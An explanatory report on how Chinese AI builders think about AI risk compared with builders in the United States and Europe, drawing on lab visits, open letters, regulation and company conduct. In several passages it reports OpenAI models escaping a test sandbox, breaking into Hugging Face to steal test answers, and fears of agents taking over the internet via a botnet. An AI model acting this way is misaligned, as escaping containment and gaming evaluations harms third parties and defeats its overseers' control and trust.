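# How Chinese AI builders view progress and risk, compared with their peers in the United States and Europe

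## The claim about Chinese AI builders, and the terms needed to judge it

Most of the world's strongest AI models come from companies in the United States and China. In this report, a builder is someone who trains AI models at a company or lab, or directs the training. Reporters, analysts and visitors to Chinese labs often say that builders in China care about making the models better and say little about catastrophe or social consequences, while safety is a constant subject in American labs and in European policy.

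Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, put the claim in its plainest form after visiting most of the leading Chinese labs in the spring of 2026. He asked researchers there about the economics of AI and its long-term social risks. Far fewer of them than in the United States had developed opinions or any drive to influence the outcome, he wrote in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. "Their role is to build the best model." Questions beyond that met with polite confusion, as if he had put them to the wrong person. A New York Times article that ran as The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* made a related contrast between companies: Chinese firms concentrate on everyday applications, and many leading American firms on more abstract goals. ("Doomer" is a mostly mocking word for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.)

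In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes a policy argument he often hears: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot. The premise that China will not slow down depends partly on what Chinese AI builders think of the danger. Thompson adds that many people who rely on this premise begin by admitting they are not China experts.

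### Four claims in one

The general claim runs together at least four statements, and each could be true without the others:

1. Chinese builders believe that the risk is small or distant.
2. They do not discuss it in public.
3. They do not think that dealing with it is their job.
4. Their companies do less about it than American companies do.

Lin, an invented engineer, trains models at a start-up in Beijing. She thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that people will lose control of AI systems within her lifetime. She has never said so in public, and at work she leaves the matter to the government and to colleagues who test each model before release as thoroughly as anyone in California. Her silence and her view that the problem is someone else's job do not mean that she thinks the risk is small or that her company neglects it. A visitor who raised the subject would probably get a shrug, and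 might wrongly conclude that she was not worried.

Lambert's observation is mostly about how researchers see their job. He found that they had few opinions and little wish to shape events, but he doesn't report in Interconnects that any of them told him the danger was slight. Inferring their beliefs about the danger from his visits goes beyond what he observed, and Lin shows how such an inference can be wrong.

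It matters which of the four is true. A builder who thinks the danger is remote might change her mind after seeing an experiment. One who already worries but considers the subject the state's responsibility doesn't need the experiment, and only a change in her duties would make a difference. If the gap is in what companies do, regulators could close it without changing anyone's opinion.

All four claims also compare Chinese builders with American or European ones, sometimes implicitly. Any of them can be false because the American or European builders worry less about risk, or do less about it, than the American labs' reputation suggests.

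### Terms

*Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. It is much narrower than "AI risk" in ordinary reporting, which also includes unemployment, fraud, fake videos and dependence on chatbots. A researcher can worry about jobs but not extinction, or the reverse. Lambert's questions about economics and social effects ranged well beyond existential risk, so a puzzled response to them is weak evidence of what a researcher thinks about extinction.

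*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. *Recursive self-improvement* is a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world. Americans more often imagine it arriving suddenly and entirely in software, through recursive self-improvement. Someone who expects AGI to emerge slowly can sincerely hold it as a goal without seeing it as an emergency.

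Analysts often ask whether China is "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is near and will matter more than any other technology. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises first asking "what do you mean by AGI, and who do you mean by China?" She examined Way to AGI, a Chinese community wiki with over two million visitors. Among its hundreds of documents, she found two that deal with AGI as a concept. Much of the rest teaches people to assemble and sell simple AI products. The wiki's users are mostly hobbyists and product managers, some of them graphic designers or estate agents looking for a new trade. Their lack of interest in the theory of AGI doesn't show what the people who train DeepSeek's models think, and those builders may well think differently. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both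 name AGI as a goal, although he called himself an outlier in thinking that Chinese firms are more AGI-pilled than most people believe.

*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot withdraw the weights once they are released, and users who run the model on their own machines can modify it so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Whether to publish weights is therefore a safety question as well as a commercial one, and it comes up more often in China, where most labs publish theirs.

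### Who builds the models

A handful of start-ups and several large technology groups train China's leading models.

Among the start-ups, DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started. Its R1 model made it famous in January 2025, and rival labs respect it as the best of them at research, though it is far from leading the market. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Its Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, in Beijing in 2019. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation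 (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, competes on price. One San Francisco company cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026).

The large companies have other businesses that their AI can serve. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing company, has the Qwen team. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that other developers had derived over 100,000 models from Qwen, the largest such family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot and keeps its best models closed. Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, offers its chatbot free. Meituan delivers food and Xiaomi sells phones and other electronics, yet both train general-purpose models and release the weights. Lambert, in Interconnects,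 attributed this to a wish to control the technology their products will depend on. He thought similar companies in the United States would just buy the service.

The Chinese companies' AI businesses are small next to the American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the capabilities and resources of AI developers, reports in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

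Two state-backed institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also train models. They rely more on public funding than on revenue from customers, so their scientists have to satisfy different people than scientists at companies do.

University scientists are harder to classify, because many of them also work in companies. Epoch AI lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 as joint products of Z.ai and Tsinghua. Interconnected (2026), by another member of Lambert's travelling party, reports that most interns at leading Chinese labs are still doctoral students, stay for one or two years, and have the same access to data and computing power as permanent staff. Lambert says OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships. A survey of Chinese doctoral students may therefore reach some of the people who train the models, which is unlikely for a similar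 survey in America. A professor who signs a warning about AI may also have students on a company's training team.

### The distance from the American frontier

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were about six to seven months behind the best American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives that range, and 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months. The lag has been fairly steady. Epoch AI found that it averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14.

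To express a gap in months, an evaluator has to find the American model that a Chinese model equals and then count back to the American model's release. CAISI finds the match with a technique from school testing, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The probability that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function. This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty. Fitting this formula to the results of many models on many tasks at once puts all the models on a single scale.

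CAISI (2026) used that method to place DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April, about eight months behind, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model matched American models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has never published, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can prepare for public tests, on purpose or by accident, and they choose which results to publish. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the contest, but it settled on its tests before seeing the results.

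The gap also varies by skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was similar overall to an American model from December 2025 and similar in hacking ability to one from February 2026. That is a lag of six months overall and four months in hacking.

Estimates outside this range usually measure something else. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at a record low of 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure compares scores on one set of tests, LiveBench, where the best DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4. A difference in points does not convert into months. Only three of the top 15 models on the same list were Chinese. Seven weeks later China looked further behind. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47 points and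 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported those scores and suggested that the lag could grow to nine months as American officials tighten access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy. Part of the drop came from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method, which set the Chinese models back somewhat.

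Chinese builders are six or seven months behind American labs, close enough that their views on risk matter to everyone else. Because of this lag, they usually encounter a new capability after an American lab has already dealt with it, which is one proposed explanation for their reticence. ChinaTalk estimates that the lag would be 13 to 14 months without American work to follow.

### The evidence

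Five kinds of evidence bear on the four statements, but none covers all four. First-hand reports from labs come closest to showing ordinary working attitudes, but foreign visitors meet people the lab has chosen and hear what those people are willing to tell a foreigner. The heads of companies speak on the record and at length, but usually to investors, recruits or officials they want to impress. Even the leaked remarks that Thompson cites, in which Liang Wenfeng committed DeepSeek to AGI, came from a meeting with investors. Warnings by Chinese scientists show that some people in China have this worry and can voice it, but the eminent signatories are a poor sample of the engineers in their twenties who do much of the training. Most surveys question the general public, students or academic authors, so they include few builders. Company conduct is the easiest to check from outside, since anyone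 can read a published test or try a released model. But a company may run a safety test because a regulator requires it, or skip one for lack of money, and neither choice shows what the builders believe.

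## How builders in the United States and Europe talk about AI risk

### How the worry entered American labs

Worry about existential risk came to American AI labs from a small circle of philosophers, donors and bloggers, some of them in England. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that true artificial intelligence might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. It became a bestseller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts. The field had little money. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review for donors, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Elon Musk had given $10 million to a third organisation, the Future of Life Institute, to pass on to researchers.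 Readers of the forum LessWrong and the blog Slate Star Codex were arguing about the subject years before anyone had built a capable chatbot.

Sam Altman warned about the risk from AI before he ran an AI company. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more likely, but unlikely to kill everyone. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reported that he told a conference that June that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. He also said that if he were president, he would put perhaps $100 billion into safety research.

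Six months later Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, which they would co-chair. Its stated aims were to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" and to spread the benefits as widely as possible. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) responded with a parable in which the world's elites send every household instructions for a home-made nuclear bomb, so that no country can monopolise it. If one careless builder can cause a catastrophe, giving everyone the technology makes one more likely. Critics of open-weight models still make much the same objection.

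Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains his reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He thought the size of the danger depended on the choices AI builders made, so a careful company could lower the risk for everyone by getting its rivals to copy it. He calls this a "Race to the Top". As part of this strategy, he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practices.

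Concern about catastrophe is therefore part of Anthropic's pitch to recruits, and some researchers may have joined because of it. Lambert found that Chinese researchers had fewer opinions about AI risk than American ones, and some of that difference may come from this self-selection.

Culture may matter too. Some of the American alarm is older than the evidence people now cite for it. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, told Thompson that Western builders grew up on science fiction about life after AGI and believe they are building it, though he called this "sort of a hot take". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said Americans look at every safety incident and mathematical result and ask whether AGI is close. He doesn't think the people worried about safety are wrong, but he notes that they have long been drawn to their conclusion.

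### From one sentence on extinction to a call to slow down

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did, as *Statement on AI Extinction*, a launch note on LessWrong, pointed out. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

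The signatories of 2023 warned of a danger but did not ask anyone to stop building. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders. Most of the letter's supporters came from outside the labs.

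In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of American AI companies wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, with a real risk that progress would accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

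A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test answers. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes widespread alarm inside and outside the labs.

A launch-day copy of the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By 2 August, the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatories withheld their names, so speaking openly about risk apparently has negative consequences in California as well.

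The signatories are a small share of the labs' employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening, when 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, or about 4% overall. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn and some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind. The list also includes a recruiter and an account executive, who don't train models. The other 96% may have disagreed, had no view, feared for their jobs or not yet seen the letter. The letter therefore doesn't show that most American builders are worried, only that over a thousand employees are, including some of the most senior.

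The signatories also disagree with one another. In comments collected by Zvi Mowshowitz, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race in which people must coordinate "to survive". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. The wording allowed both men to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that it was too soft, because a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents when a signatory could mean the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought it was the right choice, because a blunter text would have lost signatures.

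On 12 September Amodei (2026) went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His first reason was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which had made progress "drastically faster" since about that summer. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

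His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

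Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei also said he had seen little sense in the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. He thinks they can learn a great deal from current models, and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

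Within two days the heads of three rival labs had endorsed him, but Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) shows that they had agreed on little. Altman promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. He also said companies could start without new laws or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Musk posted only "Dario is right" and made no commitment for his company. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and returned to his own July plan for an American standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. Developers would give the body their most capable models up to 30 days before release for tests, including tests for signs of deception. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary.

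### Americans who reject the alarm

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not join them. ETV Bharat reported that on 15 September he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His argument suggests that a company can hold back a product without an agreement among rivals. Amodei would answer that competition puts any company that does so at a disadvantage. Some of Zuckerberg's staff seem to share that concern, since his chief scientist and about sixty colleagues had signed the July letter.

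Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start a company in Paris, told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argues that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, lack the understanding of the physical world that planning requires, and that scaling them up won't produce human-level intelligence. If he is right, any system that could escape human control would need a design nobody has built yet, and engineers could build in safeguards as they develop it. The counter-argument is that large language models have already broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, which shows that they can do damage but not that they will reach human-level intelligence.

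The investor Marc Andreessen makes two arguments against safety regulation. In a 2023 essay he called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because machines have not evolved to fight for survival. He also wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", a line that Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes as typical of the industry's lobbying. But AI can do harm without a survival instinct, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to do well in a test. And someone can accept the second argument, which is about priorities, and still believe that the technical danger is real.

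President Trump sided with Andreessen on the race. He called the case for slowing down a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Grech (2026) in *Dario Is Right*. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to the first of his own.

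American builders also disagree about open weights. In July 2026 a group of companies and researchers published a letter defending open-weight models. Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed it. The letter's supporters argue that defenders can use open models against attacks. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* replied that attackers generally have the advantage. For example, if someone released a deadly germ, an AI model could help scientists develop a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready.

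### What the American labs do

In February 2026, seven months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic weakened the best-known safety promise in the industry. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of its frontier safety framework, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. This fits Amodei's later argument that slowing down works only if rivals do it too, but the original pledge was valuable because it did not depend on what rivals did.

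Altman said that the Hugging Face breach, the first he had felt "viscerally", had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Indian Express reported that the pause lasted a little more than two weeks, after which OpenAI released the model concerned, GPT-6 Astra, to a limited group of users. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Each time, OpenAI acted after its own systems had misbehaved. The pauses show that an American lab will give up time and revenue after something has gone wrong, which is easier than stopping as a precaution.

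The same companies are raising money to build AI faster. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing, and Musk's xAI has raised $20 billion, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. David Sacks, an investor and Trump ally, and several commentators questioned Amodei's motives. Altman said OpenAI would not list in 2026 because the safety situation made it "an ill-advised moment to go public", according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026).

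Marketing cannot explain all of the builders' worry. Altman voiced it in 2015, when he had no AI product to sell, and the anonymous signatories of the July letter gained no publicity from it. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, signed that letter under his own name and left the industry in September, accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". The more serious charge is that the worry changes too little of what the companies do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that its example draws others into the race as well as into better safety practices.

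In a policy essay on the year 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China during any slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Chinese builders hear these positions along with American calls for caution, and the state-run Global Times took Anthropic's whole essay as an attempt to hold China back.

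### Europe

In Europe the public debate is mostly about rights, product safety and dependence on foreign companies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 resembles product-safety law. The more a use of AI could harm someone's health, safety or rights, the more requirements its supplier must meet. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, faces stricter rules than a spam filter.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2025, companies that bring a new one to the EU market have had to document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by attacking them), assess and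 reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to examine four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. They must also define in advance how much risk they will accept, and report to the EU's AI Office before they release the model. European officials have made loss of control a regulatory matter, although European politicians discuss it much less than Californian engineers do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral AI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

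Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, dismisses the idea of AGI. "The whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God," he told the New York Times in 2024, adding that he was an atheist and didn't believe in AGI either. In June 2025 he told The Times of London that he worried more about people losing their skills as they rely on AI than about mass unemployment. In July he and dozens of other European executives asked Brussels to postpone parts of the AI Act for two years, arguing that the rules endangered Europe's ability to compete. Mistral signed the code of practice that same month, accepting a duty to test for loss of control even though Mensch doesn't believe in AGI.

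Not all of Europe's builders share Mensch's view, and neither do all of his employees. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) lists Mistral among the companies whose staff signed the July letter. Hassabis built DeepMind in London, though Google has owned it since 2014. He thinks AGI is a few years away and wants a body with the power to coordinate a slowdown. Mensch's public position is closer to what Lambert heard in Chinese labs than to what Amodei or Hassabis says.

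## What visitors and interviewers report from inside Chinese labs

In late April 2026, a group of American and British writers and researchers spent nine days visiting AI labs in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Several of them published what they heard, and Nathan Lambert's account drew replies from others on the trip and from readers in China.

Lambert builds models himself. AI Proem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* introduces him as a post-training lead at the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. Post-training is the later stage of training, when developers teach a language model to follow instructions and solve problems. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by a British member of the group, reports that technicians at the Chinese labs were eager to trade technical knowledge with him.

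### Lambert's account

Lambert stopped at Alibaba's Beijing campus on his way from the airport to the hotel. In the next 36 hours, he wrote in Interconnects, the group visited Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Tsinghua University, Meituan, Xiaomi and Kai-Fu Lee's lab, 01.ai. Allowing for sleep and traffic, they could have spent only a few hours at each.

At all the labs Lambert visited, a large proportion of the core contributors were students. He thought this helped the labs because students have no attachment to older methods, learn new ones quickly and will do unglamorous work if it improves the model. He also liked their freedom from "philosophical chatter that can distract scientists". He saw their lack of opinions on social risk as a strength, so he may have pressed them less on it than a visitor who thought it was negligence would have.

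He asked about the economy, social risks, what might come after a simple form of AGI, and how models should behave. He does not say how many people he asked or how many answers he got. He wrote that the confusion was clearest in long conversations with researchers who spoke excellent English, so language was unlikely to be the cause. He called such questions a "category error" to them, meaning that they did not see the questions as part of their work. One researcher replied that Chinese people want to build, citing the writer Dan Wang's argument that engineers run China and lawyers run America.

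Interconnects reports that when its writer asked about the business side of their companies, researchers also shrugged and said it wasn't their problem, whereas everyone he knows in American AI seems obsessed with funding and computing deals. Since the researchers were reticent about business as well as risk, it seems more likely that they define their job narrowly than that they have considered the danger and dismissed it.

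A researcher who had thought of becoming a professor joked that language models had already solved education, so "why would a student talk to me!" He evidently expected AI to upend a profession he cared about, but he treated this as a reason to choose a different career.

### The correction and a reply from China

On 7 May Lambert rewrote part of one paragraph and added a note explaining the change. He had originally written that the researchers' responses reflected their "extreme humility" and that they did not want to comment on issues they weren't informed about. He now writes that the responses reflect their upbringing and education in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should be structured and changed, though he adds that humility could still play a part.

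The edit changes what can be inferred from the researchers' silence. If a researcher says nothing because she hasn't studied the question, she probably has no developed opinion on it. But if she grew up learning that such questions were not hers to debate, she may never have formed a view, or she may have one and keep it from guests. A visitor cannot easily tell which. Lambert's note refers to "an unwillingness to speak on broader issues", but his main text still says that few Chinese researchers have sophisticated opinions. His new explanation makes that claim harder to be sure of.

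If researchers are silent out of humility, they should start talking as they learn more about the risks, whereas a habit acquired at school could persist however much they learn. Lambert inferred both explanations from the same conversations, and he does not report that any researcher offered either one.

In the comments under the article on Interconnects, a reader who claimed to work at one of the labs, but whose identity is unverified, made two criticisms. The first was that rivalry between Chinese labs is real, and Lambert may have missed it because people did not want to show it to a visitor. The second was that building superintelligence requires not only strong engineering but also people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence" and thinking that covers society, politics and morality. The reader wrote that, in practice, a pure engineering mindset and power often overwhelm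 these broader perspectives.

The first criticism is about method, because if hosts hid their quarrels with other labs, they could also have hidden their worries. *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) offers some support for this. Matt White, chief technology officer of the PyTorch Foundation, travelled with Lambert and heard of two teams at one company that were working on the same problem and refused to share results. The second criticism supports Lambert's observation but rejects his approval of what he saw. If the commenter really works at a lab, at least one Chinese builder has developed opinions about responsibility and was more willing to express them in an online comment than a researcher might be in a face-to-face meeting.

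Another reader argued that Chinese universities offer far less general education than American ones, so engineers leave social and ethical questions to specialists. Many Chinese scholars debate those questions, this reader wrote, but rarely with engineers. A different reader disputed Lambert's claim that China has no equivalent of the long American podcasts that turn scientists into public figures, and recommended the interviewer Zhang Xiaojun.

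### The same trip through other eyes

Kevin Xu estimated that the group met researchers from about 85% of the leading labs. In *ChinAI Mood* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnected, he reports that few of the young researchers had thought much about the social consequences of their work. When the visitors asked them to define AGI, several people at different labs gave the same answer: "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" He heard no worry in it. The researchers seemed to wonder whether a machine could surpass its maker, and said that if it did, they would happily move on to something else.

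Xu also reports that they all wanted AI to be safe and not do bad things, but thought their government should make sure of that and was able to. This is direct evidence for the third of the four statements, that Chinese builders do not see dealing with the risk as their job. It also shows that they had an opinion on the subject. An American who signed the July letter would dispute their belief that the state can handle it, since the letter's premise is that nobody yet has the tools to slow AI down.

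Afra Wang, the only member of the group who grew up in China, heard the same sentence about being replaced but interpreted it differently. In *Mandate of AI* (2026), she calls it "the wisdom of what not to say". She thinks that when Westerners might write down every word, the safest future to describe is one in which you become redundant and AI does useful work, as the state intends. She finds Lambert's observation very accurate but rejects the temperament of Chinese engineers as the explanation. She thinks China has an unwritten social contract under which the state decides what AI is for and companies build it.

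Xu and Wang sat in many of the same meetings, but Xu took the sentence as sincere curiosity and Wang took it as tact. The wording alone doesn't show who is right. Both could be, if people find it easy to repeat a safe answer that they also believe.

White writes that in eight days, no one described their work on AI agents as building tools to replace colleagues. They talked about AI as a way for individuals to do more, or to leave a big company and start their own. The Lingua Sinica writer, however, met a technician at Moonshot who was more worried about AI's effect on jobs than about existential risk, so White's account alone would give the wrong impression that Chinese builders don't think about job losses. These reports don't strictly contradict one another, because a person can define AGI as the machine that replaces him and still sell today's product as a helper.

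The travellers agree more closely on existential risk. White found that most major labs employ safety researchers who do genuine work, mostly on content moderation, regulatory compliance and preventing misuse. He found little of the discussion of existential danger that he associates with Anthropic and OpenAI. Technicians at Moonshot told the group that safety research was "overrated", arguing that a start-up with so little computing power had little need to study the dangers of superintelligence in its models.

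The same Lingua Sinica article describes a developer who trained AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and whose main difficulty was stopping the agent from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, drawing partly on the work of METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The writer treats this as an immediate, practical concern, in contrast to Silicon Valley's interest in AGI. But less than three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Amodei cited the attack as a reason to fear losing control of AI. The Chinese developer was already working on the problem that alarmed American builders, but described it as a fault to fix. A visitor who listened only for words like "extinction" or "superintelligence" would have missed this concern.

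### Interviews and visits on other occasions

A year earlier, Wang had met an engineer with very different habits, whom she calls H. Her interview with him appeared in 2025 as *Topology of "China AI"*. H leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. He reads X when he wakes up and debates on LessWrong, the forum where much of the American worry about AI took shape. After ChatGPT appeared, he deleted Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, because he found only second-hand opinions there, and spent many hours on LessWrong instead. He remembers discussions about what the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, really represents. He recalls the period as exciting, before what he calls today's "AI doom anxiety".

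H, a Chinese builder, knows the American debate from the inside, though he thinks he is unusual. He told Wang that China's AI scene is inventive and fiercely competitive but suffers from "metaphysical poverty", with everyone busy executing and few stopping to ask what the technology fundamentally is. He thought Silicon Valley had the opposite problem, too many philosopher kings. His account matches Lambert's observation, but H is a colleague of the people he describes and hears them when no foreign guest is present.

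Wang also suggested to H that Chinese founders talk about AGI mainly because the term brings prestige and subsidies. He answered "Completely," and named Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as perhaps the only exception. This is weaker evidence because Wang raised the idea herself. H is also anonymous, and Wang translated, edited and rearranged the conversation. She assumes that China has countless engineers like him but offers no evidence of how many.

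In July 2026, three months after Lambert's trip, other visitors came to Shanghai for the World AI Conference. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with rules, which developers already find burdensome, and seldom as a research priority of their own. Loss of human control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. The labs defined AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and considered it one long-term goal among several. Xu heard something similar in separate conversations in April.

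Several people at the conference told Graylin that if America really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because labs that are short of it are more likely to cut corners. This could be true, but anyone who wanted American chip restrictions lifted would also say it, so it is better evidence of how Chinese labs argue their case than of what they would do with more chips.

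Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster, spent two weeks in Beijing and Shanghai around the same conference. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he says there is much more going on in Chinese AI safety and governance than Westerners typically assume. According to the programme notes, he devoted the second part of his report to arguing against the idea that China does not care, comparing the two countries' safeguards, regulations and research institutions. His emphasis differs from Lambert's, but their findings are compatible because Labenz looked at what the whole country does, while Lambert asked model builders what they thought.

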